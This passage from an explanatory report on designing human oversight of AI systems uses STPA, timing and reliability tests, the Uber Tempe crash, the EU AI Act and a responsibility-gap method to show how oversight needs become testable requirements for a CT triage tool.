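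The team turns the hazard into a constraint that no patient with a bleed may wait longer than her condition allows. It can add a second constraint that if such a patient does wait too long, the hospital must detect this and get her scan read. Oversight often enters the analysis here, but the constraint does not yet require a person, since a timer, a second algorithm or a doctor might satisfy it.

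In the second step, the team draws the control structure, a diagram that places each controller above whatever it controls, with commands running down and feedback running up. For the CT tool, the safety officer sits above the tool, the tool sits above the worklist, and the radiologist can also change the worklist. The diagram may already show that someone can give a command but lacks the feedback to know when to give it, or can see a problem but has no means to act on it. Drawing it also prompts the team to consider how several overseers work together. If two people can each stop the tool directly, they can act quickly, but each may assume that the other will do it. A chain of command makes responsibility clearer but slows the reaction.

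The team works out what feedback people need by looking at their responsibilities. Leveson and Thomas give the example of an airliner's automatic brakes. The flight crew are responsible for monitoring the brake control unit, and for disabling it and braking manually if it malfunctions. They need to know when it is malfunctioning, so the unit should report its faults to them.

This derivation is harder for a trained model. A brake unit can often detect a broken sensor, but when the CT tool misses a bleed, it may produce the same low score as for a healthy patient, with no fault to report. The safety officer therefore needs another source of feedback, such as a count of the bleeds that radiologists later find on low-scored scans.

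In the third step, engineers examine how each command could lead to a hazard. An earlier *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) lists four types of unsafe control action and gives sentence templates for turning them into constraints, such as "Controller X shall provide" a command under a stated condition. The table applies the four types to the safety officer's command to switch off automatic reordering.

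| Type | Unsafe control action | Resulting constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | The officer leaves reordering on while the tool misses bleeds on scans from a new scanner | The officer shall switch reordering off when misses on any scanner exceed a set limit |
| Provided when it causes a hazard | She switches it off while the tool is working well, and patients with bleeds wait in order of arrival | She shall not switch it off while misses are within the limit and no other fault is present |
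| Too early, too late or out of order | She switches it off after the affected patients have already waited too long | She shall switch it off within a set time after the limit is exceeded |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | She turns reordering back on before anyone has checked the repair | She shall keep it off until the repair has passed its check |

In the last step, the team asks why each unsafe action might occur. Suppose the officer leaves reordering on because she believes the tool is working well. She may believe this because her dashboard shows one average for all scanners, and the new one contributes only a few scans. Or the figures may be correct but a week old. A careful officer could make the same mistake in either case, so more training would not help much. The remedy is a dashboard that shows each scanner separately and updates soon after each reading.

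STPA lists things that could go wrong and the constraints that would prevent them. It does not calculate how likely they are or show whether the officer can meet a constraint such as "the officer shall switch it off within a set time". To find out, the team needs two further tests, one of time and one of reliability.

### Is there enough time?

An overseer can prevent a particular harm only if this inequality holds:

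time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act + the machine's response time < time left before harm becomes unavoidable

The time available for an overseer to intervene starts when they could first perceive the danger, which may be long after the system went wrong. It ends when the harm can no longer be prevented. For a moving car, this is the last moment at which full braking would still prevent the collision.

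It is easy to forget the time the machine takes to respond after a person intervenes. If the safety officer switches off reordering, the new list still has to reach the radiologist, and she has to finish the scan in front of her before she opens the next one. The team should also base its estimates on how long a slow overseer takes on a bad night, because a design that works for the average person fails for many others. Makers of road vehicles use formal classes to rate how controllable a situation is.

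The CT tool may leave minutes or hours to respond, so somebody watching the list could pass the test, but a Friday audit would not. Many AI-based systems leave far less time. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) describes highly autonomous systems as typically faster than human reactions, which makes real-time monitoring impossible. Developers can slow such a system down or limit the decisions it may make, but they then lose some of the performance that justified the automation.

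Engineers may also be able to have the system warn the overseer earlier, or let a machine make the fast response and leave slower decisions, such as how to set its thresholds, to a person.

### Is the overseer reliable enough?

A person with enough time may still miss the danger. Suppose, with invented figures, that a system fails dangerously 10⁻³ times an hour, or once in 1,000 hours, and that the tolerable rate of harm is 10⁻⁶ an hour, or once in a million hours. If every failure that the overseer misses causes harm, then:

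failures per hour × share missed ≤ tolerable rate

10⁻³ × share missed ≤ 10⁻⁶

The overseer may therefore miss at most 1 failure in 1,000. A miss is any failure she fails to stop, whether she looked away, misread the screen, froze or acted too late.

This target is demanding and hard to check, because nobody could learn an overseer's true miss rate by watching her at work. If she worked 1,700 hours a year, she would encounter fewer than two failures a year and would need almost 600 years to encounter 1,000.

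Making the machine more reliable helps less than one would calculate from its failure rate alone. If the team cuts failures to 10⁻⁴ an hour, the overseer is allowed to miss 1 in 100, but she meets a failure only about once in six years. *Human-controllable AI* notes that people who continuously monitor a reliable system pay less attention and become less sensitive to abnormalities. If her miss rate rose from 1 in 200 to 1 in 20, also invented figures, the combined rate of harm would be the same as before the improvement.

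The share of errors a supervisor misses must also be measured on cases where the machine fails, which are unlikely to be typical. A faint bleed on a blurred scan is hard for both the tool and the radiologist to detect. If the team measures her performance on ordinary scans, it will overestimate how many of the tool's errors she would catch.

Adding a second overseer raises a similar problem. If each of two people misses 1 failure in 30, the pair will miss 1 in 900 only if their misses are independent. But two people who look at the same misleading dashboard will tend to miss the same failures, and each may relax because the other is there.

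### When the overseer makes things worse

The calculation so far assumes that intervening does no harm. Suppose the overseer also steps in needlessly once in 1,000 hours, and that 1 in 100 of these interventions causes an accident. This adds 10⁻⁵ accidents an hour, ten times the tolerable rate, even if she never misses a real failure. The full test is therefore:

failures per hour × share missed + needless interventions per hour × share that cause harm ≤ tolerable rate

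The two terms trade off against each other. An overseer who waits until she is sure before intervening will interrupt less often but miss more problems than one who intervenes at the slightest doubt. Unnecessary interventions can also do harm. An officer who mistakenly switches off the CT tool's reordering delays the patients whose bleeds the tool had found. The emergency brake has its strict limit on false activations for a similar reason.

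The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) calls human oversight effective when it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. Even an alert overseer would fail this definition if she caused more harm than she prevented.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, had one operator in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

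| Time before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Radar detects the pedestrian; the software classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down towards her phone |
| 5.2–2.5 s | The classification switches between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle; no predicted path crosses the car's | Still looking down |
| 1.5 s | The software plans to steer around an unknown object | Still looking down |
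| 1.2 s | The software classes the situation as an emergency and holds back braking for one second, without an alert | Looks up about 1 s before impact |
| 0.2 s | An alert sounds as the software starts a gradual slowdown | Eyes on the road |
| 0.02 s | The operator's steering disengages the automated driving | Turns the wheel |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The software had failed to predict the pedestrian's path because its design did not allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and because it discarded the record of her previous positions each time it changed its classification of her.

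An operator who was watching the road could have had enough time to stop the car. The car was finishing a curve when it first detected the pedestrian, so even an attentive driver might not have seen her at that moment. It reached the straight 3.9 seconds before impact, about 243 feet from the point of impact. NTSB calculates that full braking within 1.9 seconds of reaching the straight would have stopped the car in time, and estimates that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to respond.

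The figure of 1.9 seconds seems a cautious estimate of the time available to respond. It appears to be the time to impact minus the 2.1 seconds the car needs to stop. But a car braking to a stop covers only about half the distance it would cover in the same time without slowing. At the investigators' braking figure of 0.92 g, the car would stop from 44 mph in about 70 feet, which leaves roughly 2.6 seconds if the brakes reach full force at once. If we assume an operator needs 1.5 seconds to respond, both estimates leave enough time.

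The car alerted its operator 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for her to stop it. Even if the alert had sounded a second earlier, when the software recognised the emergency, the car would have been about 76 feet away and needed nearly 70 feet to stop, leaving her a tenth of a second to react. Uber also expected operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent, not merely because the software had misclassified something, and waiting until then would use up some of the little time they had. The arrangement could work only if the operator watched constantly and recognised the danger before the software did.

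The machine's response was slow too. Uber had limited the software's braking to 7 m/s² and the rate at which braking could increase to 5 m/s³. The car would take 1.4 seconds to reach the braking limit, longer than the 1.2 seconds left when it recognised the emergency. Uber later raised the 5 m/s³ limit to 20 m/s³, which cuts the time needed to reach the braking limit to about a third of a second.

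The reliability test gives a much worse result. While the car was moving, the operator spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone, which was streaming a television show. One glance lasted 26.5 seconds. If an emergency had arisen at a random moment, she would have been looking down in about one case in three. Some glances were short enough to leave time to react, and a general miss rate cannot be estimated from one operator on one evening. But one in three is so far from 1 in 1,000 that a better estimate would hardly change the conclusion.

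A reliability test has to count deliberate neglect, such as watching television at the wheel, with every other kind of miss, because the pedestrian is in the same danger. This applies even though Uber had banned phones and the investigators named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. Uber also had reason to expect such neglect. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company had identified 18 operators who broke the phone rule, even though supervisors seldom checked the cabin videos and usually did so only after someone reported a problem.

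The NTSB describes her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the decline in monitoring that sets in when a machine rarely fails. The fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times, and she had completed it 73 times in autonomous mode. The investigators list Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency among the contributing causes. About five months before the crash, Uber had also removed the second operator from its test vehicles, partly so that it could run more of them. A tablet had simplified the second operator's note-taking, but the remaining operator now had to do it herself, and nobody sat beside her to notice a hazard or remind her of her job.

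Uber delayed braking for one second because it feared that false alarms could cause extreme manoeuvres for no reason. This concern was reasonable, and the NTSB accepts that a brief delay may make technical sense in a system under development. But Uber left the emergency to the human operator, who reacts more slowly than the car, without alerting her to it. In STPA, this would count as missing feedback, because an operator responsible for braking needs to know that the car has detected an emergency and is not braking.

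People can also cause harm when they intervene. In an earlier incident, an Uber operator took control to avoid an oncoming vehicle, steered away and hit a parked car, though that may well have been better than a head-on collision.

Under the order of risk controls, switching off the Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic emergency braking was an even more basic mistake. Both were off whenever Uber's software drove, because Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming ideal sensors. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact. Automatic braking, without any help from the driver, would have avoided the collision in 17 of the variations and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

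Uber had thus replaced a protective device with a person. After the crash, it changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo on the priority of braking commands so that the factory systems could stay on. It also removed the one-second delay, put a second operator back in the car and installed a camera that raises an alert when the driver looks away for several seconds. It lowered the maximum test speed from 45 to 25 mph, which cuts the braking distance by more than two thirds and makes the time test much easier to pass.

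### Weighing oversight against its costs

Several arrangements may pass both tests, and they will differ in cost and in how much they slow the work. Too little oversight can lead to biased results and a loss of trust, while too much human intervention makes the system inefficient and harder to use. *Navigating the Human-oversight Dilemma in AI-based Systems*, a paper for a 2025 workshop on requirements engineering, treats the choice as a problem for multi-criteria decision analysis and proposes methods for finding the conditions in which intervention helps most without losing the strengths of the AI.

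The proposal also uses an ontology, a structured vocabulary of concepts and the relations between them. For example, Sadovski, Aviv and Hadar (2024), in *Towards a Comprehensive Ontology for Requirements Engineering for AI-Powered Systems*, collected recurring themes from published research on AI requirements and sorted them into development stages, topics, stakeholders' roles and constraints. Such an ontology can help a team notice a criterion or an affected group it would otherwise forget.

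In the simplest form of multi-criteria analysis, the team lists its options, scores each one on every criterion, and multiplies each score by a weight for how much that criterion matters. The team then chooses the option with the highest total. The scores and weights below are invented for the CT tool. Higher scores are always better, so a cheap option scores high on cost.

| Option | Safety | Speed | Cost | Total with weights of 50/30/20% | Total with weights of 40/35/25% |
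|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist confirms every change to the list | 8 | 3 | 2 | 5.30 | 4.75 |
| Safety officer watches the list live | 6 | 7 | 5 | 6.10 | 6.10 |
| Safety officer audits the list weekly | 2 | 10 | 9 | 5.80 | 6.55 |

Live supervision scores highest with the first set of weights, but the weekly audit scores highest if safety gets slightly less weight, even though it cannot help any patient who is on the list today. In a weighted sum, speed and low cost can make up for poor safety. The weights may also have no objective basis, and a team under pressure to cut costs can adjust them until it gets the answer it wants.

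A sensible precaution is to weigh only the options that pass the time and reliability tests. If the CT tool needs someone who can step in while patients are still waiting, the weekly audit fails and is never scored. Weighing the remaining options would then settle matters such as whether the hospital can afford a second person on the night shift.

*Navigating the Human-oversight Dilemma in AI-based Systems* presents research in progress and leaves field testing of the methods to future studies. For now, the main argument for the approach is that it makes a team write down its trade-offs so that an auditor can question them.

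## How does a need for oversight become a requirement that can be tested?

Once a team has decided that a person should supervise the CT tool, it must write a requirement that developers can implement and testers can check. A first attempt might read "A human shall supervise the system". Some published requirements are hardly more precise. The *Catalog of General Ethical Requirements for AI Certification*, written by two researchers at the University of Bonn, offers a possible blueprint for certification. Its Requirement 01 obliges "stakeholders" to integrate human oversight and control into AI systems, "particularly in critical or ethically sensitive situations". Because it doesn't specify who these stakeholders are, a hospital and its supplier could both agree to it and each expect the other to integrate the oversight.

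### What the sentence leaves out

ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148 is the international standard on requirements engineering, the work of finding, writing and managing requirements. The current edition, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2018), has separate clauses on the characteristics of a single requirement, those of a set of requirements, and the language to use. ISO confirmed this edition in April 2025, but DIN's *Systems and software engineering*, a project page of the German standards institute, lists a revision that began in February 2026 as a committee draft.

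Four of the standard's criteria are enough to show what is wrong with the sentence. The table's definitions follow the *Guide to Writing Requirements V4* (2023) from the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE), a professional body.

| Criterion | Meaning | Problem with "A human shall supervise the system" |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The text describes the capability, conditions and constraints well enough to meet the need behind it | It leaves open who supervises, which function, at what hours, and what this person does about an error |
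| Consistency | Requirements do not conflict or overlap, and each word has one meaning throughout the set | "System" may or may not include the worklist, and another requirement may already fill the same radiologist's shift |
| Feasibility | The team can meet the requirement within its limits on cost, time and safety, at acceptable risk | Nobody has checked whether one person can read scans and watch the list at once |
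| Verifiability | A test can satisfy the approving authority that the product meets the requirement | Hardly any observation would count as a failure |

A doctor who sits in the reading room all night and never looks at the list arguably satisfies the sentence. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) reads Article 14 of the AI Act as requiring that a human be able to override the system, not that one be present. On that reading, the doctor would not satisfy the article.

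INCOSE also advises against words such as "adequate", "appropriate" and "effective", and escape clauses such as "as appropriate". Article 14 would fail this check, since it calls for people to oversee the system "effectively" and for the provider to enable them "as appropriate and proportionate". The law covers both hiring software and medical devices, so it can hardly set one time limit for all of them. A provider therefore cannot copy the article's wording into its specification as a requirement.

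Another INCOSE rule is to avoid "be able to". "The radiologist shall be able to move any scan to the top of the list" is testable but breaks this rule, which is useful here because the sentence is about the radiologist rather than the software to be built. "When the radiologist selects a scan, the worklist shall move it to the top within 2 seconds" makes it clear that the software must move the scan. It also makes it obvious that no one has yet specified when the radiologist should select a scan.

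Some researchers have tried to turn the AI Act's requirements into checks that a team can carry out. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) lists several for Article 14. One is to confirm that a human operator can take control at any time during operation, which a tester can try in each operating state. Another is to assess whether operators can supervise the system and intervene when necessary. For this second check, the assessor still has to decide when intervention is necessary, which is the hardest part.

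For *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo to turn Articles 9 to 15 of the Act into guiding questions for makers of recruitment software. The questions on oversight include who oversees the system, at which stage and with what training. A team that answers them has most of what it needs for a complete requirement, but must still add measurable limits. Punzi and colleagues also describe a feasibility problem. A provider that builds on another company's general-purpose model may not get the technical information it needs, and its customers may then struggle to oversee the product. For example, recruiters can't meet even a well-written requirement to know which CVs the model misreads if nobody outside the model's maker has that information.

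### Looking for responsibility gaps

Criteria help a team find faults in requirements it has already written, but they are less useful for finding missing ones. In *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (first version November 2025, since revised), Mao, Keung and colleagues propose a method for finding missing requirements. They argue that requirements engineers have well-developed ways to derive requirements for safety, security, privacy and ethics, but nothing comparable for human oversight.

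The method centres on responsibility gaps, where no person can fairly be held accountable for what an AI system does, typically because those formally in charge lacked control over it or did not understand it. Mao and colleagues look for these gaps by describing the system and the people separately, then checking each combination. They wrote the method for software built on generative AI, but its basic categories depend little on the AI being generative.

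The paper's example is an assistant that reviews contracts in a law firm. It analyses each clause, flags risks and proposes changes. A paralegal reviews the suggestions and passes the contract to a senior lawyer, who oversees the process.

The analyst first identifies which of four patterns the system fits. Each pattern combines one of two levels of control frequency, which is how often people can intervene in what the AI does, with one of two levels of transparency, which is how much of the AI's reasoning and uncertainty they can see.

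| | High transparency | Low transparency |
|---|---|---|
| **High control** | Co-generation, such as an adaptive writing assistant | Blind steering, such as a real-time recommendation tool whose updates are opaque |
| **Low control** | Review and approve, such as a tool that drafts structured reports | Autonomous generation, such as automatic summaries without feedback along the way |

Mao and colleagues rate the contract assistant low on control because it works without human steering between upload and result, low on transparency because its suggestions are hard to trace back to legal rules, and high on sensitivity because mistakes are expensive. These ratings make it a case of autonomous generation. Analysts can also add other factors.

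In the second step, analysts classify the people involved by their authority and their interaction with the system. Authority can be operational, supervisory or audit, and interaction can be active control, approval, monitoring or correction. Mao and colleagues consider five of the twelve combinations common. An operator steers the system directly, and a maintainer corrects it afterwards. A reviewer and a coordinator both have supervisory authority, but the reviewer approves outputs and the coordinator monitors the process. An auditor checks compliance afterwards. In the law firm, the paralegal is a reviewer and the senior lawyer is a coordinator. Here too, analysts can add factors such as expertise or workload.

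In the third step, the analyst pairs the system's pattern with each role. Mao and colleagues provide a lookup table for this, one of three they call Deductive Backbone Tables. It has four patterns as rows and five roles as columns, and each cell gives a typical gap. The table below lists the row for autonomous generation vertically, with an added column that applies it to the CT tool.

| Role | Typical gap | How it might look with the CT tool |
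|---|---|---|
| Operator | Disempowerment: the person answers for results of processes they cannot see | A doctor answers for delays in a list that the tool put in order |
| Reviewer | Accountability: the person formally approves results without authority to change them | A radiologist signs off the order of the list but has no way to alter it |
| Coordinator | Ownership: several people share responsibility and none clearly takes it | The safety officer and the senior radiologist each assume that the other is checking the new scanner |
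| Maintainer | Reactive: the person acts only after harm, and prevention belongs to nobody | An engineer retrains the model after doctors report missed bleeds |
| Auditor | Moral: justification comes only once the consequences are visible | A Friday audit explains what went wrong on Monday |

Analysts should use the table to find a possible gap, then check whether it fits the product. In the law firm, the typical gap for a reviewer does not quite fit, because the paralegal can modify suggestions. Mao and colleagues instead describe her gap as having to approve changes without enough evidence to judge them. The table also lists a gap for every combination, so it can never show that a product has none. And because control is either high or low, two analysts may classify the same product differently. One could say the radiologist has high control because she can move scans in the CT list at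 any time, while another might say control is low because nobody steers the tool before it sorts. They would look up different rows and start from different gaps. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that their treatment of control and transparency is too simple for complex cases.

### Five steps from gap to requirement

In the fourth step, the team turns gaps into requirements using whatever technique it already knows. A team that uses a scenario-based technique would write a scenario for each gap, showing how people and the system prevent it. Mao and colleagues mainly use goal-oriented requirements engineering, in which analysts start from what the system is supposed to achieve and work towards what each part must do. A team could apply its five steps to blurred scans in the CT example as follows.

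1. **Identify goals.** A radiologist looks at each blurred scan in time, whatever score the tool gave it.
2. **Refine goals.** She learns that the scan is blurred while it is still in the queue, and she opens it soon enough.
3. **Assign agents.** The worklist software is responsible for telling her, and she is responsible for opening the scan.
4. **Find obstacles.** The queue shows only scores. She may also be busy with another patient when the scan comes in.
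5. **Derive requirements.** The software shall mark blurred scans, the radiologist shall open marked scans within a time limit, and the software shall call someone else if she does not.

An analyst could reach this result without a table of gaps, but the gap analysis gives them a reason to consider the radiologist's position in the first step, when it is easy to write goals only about the tool.

The requirements that Mao and colleagues derive for the contract assistant in the fifth step still need work. They contain the word "adequate" and give no time limits, so a tester would have to decide what to measure. A team can use the method to learn that a reviewer needs more evidence, but must find out elsewhere how much she needs and how quickly.

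### How well the method worked in a trial

Mao and colleagues tested their method with 24 people from Hong Kong, mainland China, Japan and Australia. Seventeen were computer science students, and the others were three software engineers, two quantitative analysts and two early-career researchers. Each participant wrote requirements for two imaginary hospital products. One was an assistant that works out treatment plans with a physician and shows its reasoning, and the other automatically writes and sends follow-up messages to discharged patients. As a baseline, participants used only the five goal-oriented steps for one product. For the other, they analysed patterns, roles and gaps before using the same steps.

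Afterwards they rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that the new method was better than the baseline, for six qualities and overall. In the revised version of the paper, two independent experts also rated the requirements themselves from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent). The experts did not know which method had produced which document, and they discussed their differences until they agreed on a score.

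| Quality | Participants: new method is better | Experts: baseline | Experts: new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.33 | 3.63 | 3.67 |
| Consistency | 4.04 | 3.67 | 4.46 |
| Process traceability (the reasoning is easy to follow) | 4.08 | 3.79 | 3.71 |
| Feasibility | 3.63 | 3.75 | 3.96 |
| Representational traceability (the documents record the links) | 4.46 | 3.67 | 4.46 |
| Conformance (the documents follow the intended form) | 4.17 | 4.21 | 4.58 |
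| Overall | 4.33 | 3.71 | 3.88 |

The experts gave the new method a higher mean on six of the seven items, but the size of the difference varies a lot. If they gave each participant's document a whole-number score, completeness rose by a total of one point across all 24 documents, compared with 19 points for consistency. One would expect completeness to improve most if the method uncovered requirements that people otherwise miss. Mao and colleagues conclude that the method's main benefit in the study was to make the documents more coherent, rather than to increase the number or breadth of concerns that participants found.

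The gain in conformance is also less impressive than it looks, because Mao and colleagues interpret it as a closer match to the document structure that their own method prescribes. Participants thought the new method was better for process traceability, while the experts thought it was slightly worse. One explanation in the paper is that participants used the analysis in their heads and did not write down all the links.

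The participants' ratings are weaker evidence than the experts'. People asked to agree that a method they have just learned is better may do so out of politeness. Mao and colleagues describe the task order as counterbalanced, but only the order of the products varied. Everyone used the baseline first and the new method second, so practice or fatigue could have affected the comparison. The new method took only slightly longer, averaging 30.6 minutes against 29.1, although some participants complained about the learning curve.

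The half-hour task about an invented hospital also differs from a real project, in which engineers negotiate with customers and work under deadlines. None of the 24 participants described themselves as very familiar with goal-oriented requirements engineering, and 11 chose one of the two lowest levels of familiarity. Experienced engineers might gain less from the extra structure because they already ask these questions, or more because they have the patience to use it properly. Mao and colleagues call their results initial evidence and say that nobody has yet validated the method in industrial projects.

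The trial also did not measure verifiability, although Mao and colleagues list it among the standard's quality attributes, so the trial provides no evidence that the method leads to requirements that are easier to test. Nobody built the products to find out whether people supervised them better. On this evidence, a team could reasonably use the method as a checklist for roles it may have forgotten, and rely on other techniques for the limits and tests.

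### Why each requirement needs two sides

For each oversight function, the team needs at least one requirement for the system and at least one for the people. For example, when a system marks a blurred scan, the mark helps the patient only if someone reacts to it, and a radiologist cannot react to blur that she has no way of seeing. If the requirements covered only the system or only the people, the team could pass every test and still leave the patient waiting.

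Under INCOSE's definition, a requirement can apply to users, operators and maintainers, as well as procedures. Engineers can therefore write "The radiologist shall", though they sometimes hesitate because their specification is supposed to describe a product.

The AI Act divides responsibilities between provider and deployer in a similar way. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) criticises the Act for placing only minimal obligations on deployers to implement the oversight measures that providers leave to them. Since deployers must follow the instructions for use, a provider should include its human-side requirements there and, if safety depends on them, also in the contract. The provider cannot require a hospital to staff the night shift, but it can state that nobody has shown automatic reordering to be safe without that staffing.

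Mao and colleagues cite earlier findings that organisations can shift liability for AI errors onto designated human reviewers, however transparent the documents are. A team that assigns duties to people in a specification can reduce this risk by checking that each duty comes with a requirement that gives the person the means to fulfil it.

### The opening sentence, rewritten

The five requirements below replace "A human shall supervise the system" for one part of the problem, a blurred scan that the CT tool has moved down the list. All figures are invented. In this example, clinicians have decided that a radiologist must open such a scan within 20 minutes of its arrival.

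| | Who must meet it | Requirement | Acceptance criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Worklist software | When a scan arrives with motion blur of grade 3 or worse, the worklist shall mark it "check by eye" within 1 minute | The software marks 300 out of 300 recorded blurred scans in time |
| R2 | Duty radiologist | When the mark appears, the duty radiologist shall open the scan within 10 minutes | In simulated night shifts with a normal workload, duty radiologists open 59 out of 59 marked scans in time |
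| R3 | Worklist software | When a marked scan has stayed unopened for 10 minutes, the worklist shall page the on-call radiologist within 1 minute | The software sends 300 out of 300 pages in time, including at peak network load |
| R4 | On-call radiologist | When the page arrives, the on-call radiologist shall open the scan within 8 minutes | In unannounced drills, on-call radiologists open 59 out of 59 scans in time |
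| R5 | Hospital | For each hour in which the tool reorders the list, the hospital shall roster two different trained radiologists, one on duty and one on call | Rosters for 90 days show no hour without both |

The time limits add up to the 20 minutes that the clinicians allow (1 + 10 + 1 + 8). If R2 is later relaxed to 15 minutes because the night shift is busy, the set becomes inconsistent, although each requirement still looks fine by itself. *Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming* (2022), which covers self-adaptive software that works with people, recommends specifying requirements formally enough to capture such timing constraints. It also recommends involving the future human partners and going through realistic situations with them. Here this would mean asking radiologists who work nights whether 10 minutes is possible before putting it in a contract.

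The condition in R1 refers to blur that radiologists have graded, and the project's glossary would have to define the grades. If the condition were "when the image-quality score is below 0.6" instead, a product could pass the test even if it scored blurred scans as sharp, although this version would be easier to write because the software computes that score anyway.

The sample sizes are chosen so that a perfect result supports each claim with 95% confidence. If software failed on 1% of blurred scans, it would have only about a 5% chance of handling 300 in a row correctly (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so 300 successes in a row support the claim that it fails on less than 1%. Similarly, 59 successes in a row support the claim that radiologists open more than 95% of marked scans in time (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05). Both calculations assume that the trials are independent and resemble real use, so the team should not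 get all 59 results from one unusually motivated volunteer.

These criteria are strict. Radiologists who respond in time to 99% of scans would still fail the 59-scan test almost half the time, because it allows no late responses. The team could instead allow one late response in 93 scans, which would support the same claim. It should decide this before the test, because after a single failure someone will be tempted to explain it away.

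The figures also show where the set is weakest. Suppose the software misses 1% of blurred scans and each radiologist responds late in 5% of cases. If the pages always arrive and the two people fail independently, about 1.25% of blurred scans could wait too long, mostly because the software never marked them. Improving the blur detector would then help more than adding a third radiologist. But if the same emergency keeps both radiologists busy, the share could rise to almost 6%. In that case, the hospital would do better to choose an on-call reader who works elsewhere.

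The radiologist may open a scan in time and still miss the bleed, so the accuracy of her reading needs its own requirement. The set of requirements also does not cover sharp scans that the tool misjudges, which fall under the safety officer's limit on missed bleeds.

### One trace from hazard to test

The trace below links R1 and R2 to the earlier hazard analysis and to their tests.

| Link | Entry |
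|---|---|
| Loss | A patient dies of a bleed that doctors treated too late |
| Hazard | A patient with a bleed waits longer than her condition allows |
| Unsafe action | The duty radiologist leaves a blurred scan with a low score unopened |
| Cause | Nothing in the queue tells her that the scan is blurred |
| Responsibility gap | She answers for the scan but lacks the evidence to doubt its score |
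| Requirements | R1 for the software, R2 for the radiologist |
| Design elements | Blur detector; "check by eye" mark in the worklist |
| Tests | 300 recorded blurred scans for R1; simulated night shifts for R2 |

The trace is useful in both directions. If a designer wants to remove the mark to tidy up the screen, she can follow the trace upwards and see that R2 depends on the mark, because the radiologist's 10 minutes start when it appears. If the simulated night shifts go badly, the team can use the trace to find the cause they assumed and check whether they were right. The radiologists may have seen the mark but ignored it because too many scans had one.

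Teams should record these links while they do the analysis. The participants in Mao and colleagues' study seem to have lost some of them within half an hour, and a real project can last years. The study's tables cover only the trace from the system description to the requirements, so the team has to extend it back to the hazards and forward to the tests.

### Can anyone specify a person?

One objection to R2 and R4 is that radiologists, unlike blur detectors, can't be made to a specification. They get tired or distracted, and they learn to ignore warnings that are usually wrong. Baum and Laux say that it is difficult to set thresholds for the effectiveness of oversight because it depends on a complex interplay of technical, individual and contextual factors. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* describes the clause on automation bias in Article 14 as one that can fail in a way it anticipates and cannot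 prevent. Telling people to stay alert to their own inattention is a bit like requiring a detector to miss nothing, because it demands a result without providing a way to achieve it.

The usual reply is that a team can specify the conditions under which people supervise well, even if it cannot specify the people. A team can start with the four conditions in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. In the CT example, the mark supports epistemic access, and a command that moves the scan up the list within 2 seconds gives the radiologist causal power. To support self-control, the hospital could limit shifts to 10 hours. Sterz and colleagues suggest that causal power and epistemic access may in many situations depend on self-control, so limiting shifts may improve oversight more than adding another feature to the screen.

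A requirement on competence should also specify the kind of competence. Faas and colleagues distinguish domain experts, who can judge whether an output is right, from oversight experts, who are trained to detect AI failures. The duty radiologist has to be a domain expert, while a safety officer who watches for drift needs the skills of an oversight expert. The word "trained" in R5 doesn't specify which kind is meant, so the project's glossary would have to define it.

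The reply works for much of the problem, but a team can often measure only a stand-in for the condition it cares about. A radiologist may be only four hours into her shift but tired because she slept badly, and another may have passed the training but forgotten it. Fitting intentions are the hardest to measure. A hospital can remove some reasons for people to stop caring, such as constant false alarms or a bonus for speed, but it can't tell from a roster or a screen whether somebody is willing to do the work.

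This is why the set contains R2 as well as the conditions that support it. R2 specifies observable conduct as a rate, much as the emergency brake's designers specified the share of vehicles that its detector must find. Testers can measure these rates even though they can't predict which vehicle the detector will miss and may not know why a particular radiologist was late. The comparison has limits, because people may try harder when they know someone is testing them and may slacken after months without an incident. A test result for R2 is therefore good evidence only for conditions like those of the test, and the hospital should keep counting late responses once the tool is in use.

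R3 and R4 deal with what remains by assuming that the duty radiologist will sometimes fail. The objection is much stronger for hazards that allow no such fallback and require a miss rate closer to 1 in 1,000 than 1 in 20. A test would need about 3,000 consecutive emergencies without a miss to support a rate of 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. A team that cannot run such a test should not let the safety of its product depend on the requirement.

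## What has to be built so that a person can supervise?

The requirements for handling a blurred CT scan assume that somebody has built a mark in the worklist, a paging system and a record of who opened which scan. The AI Act gives engineers little help with building these. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues report in *Challenges of Human Oversight* that the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg noted the Act's few specifications of technical design at a seminar in the summer of 2025 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science.

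The seminar's main result was a framework that describes the parts of an oversight arrangement and how they interact. Gaube and colleagues published it in March 2026.

### A task layer inside an oversight layer

The framework separates the AI's work from the supervision of that work. The task layer contains the job, the AI system, any people who use it and the organisation around them. The oversight layer encloses the task layer and has its own goals, tools, people and rules. Overseers monitor information from the task layer and intervene in that layer.

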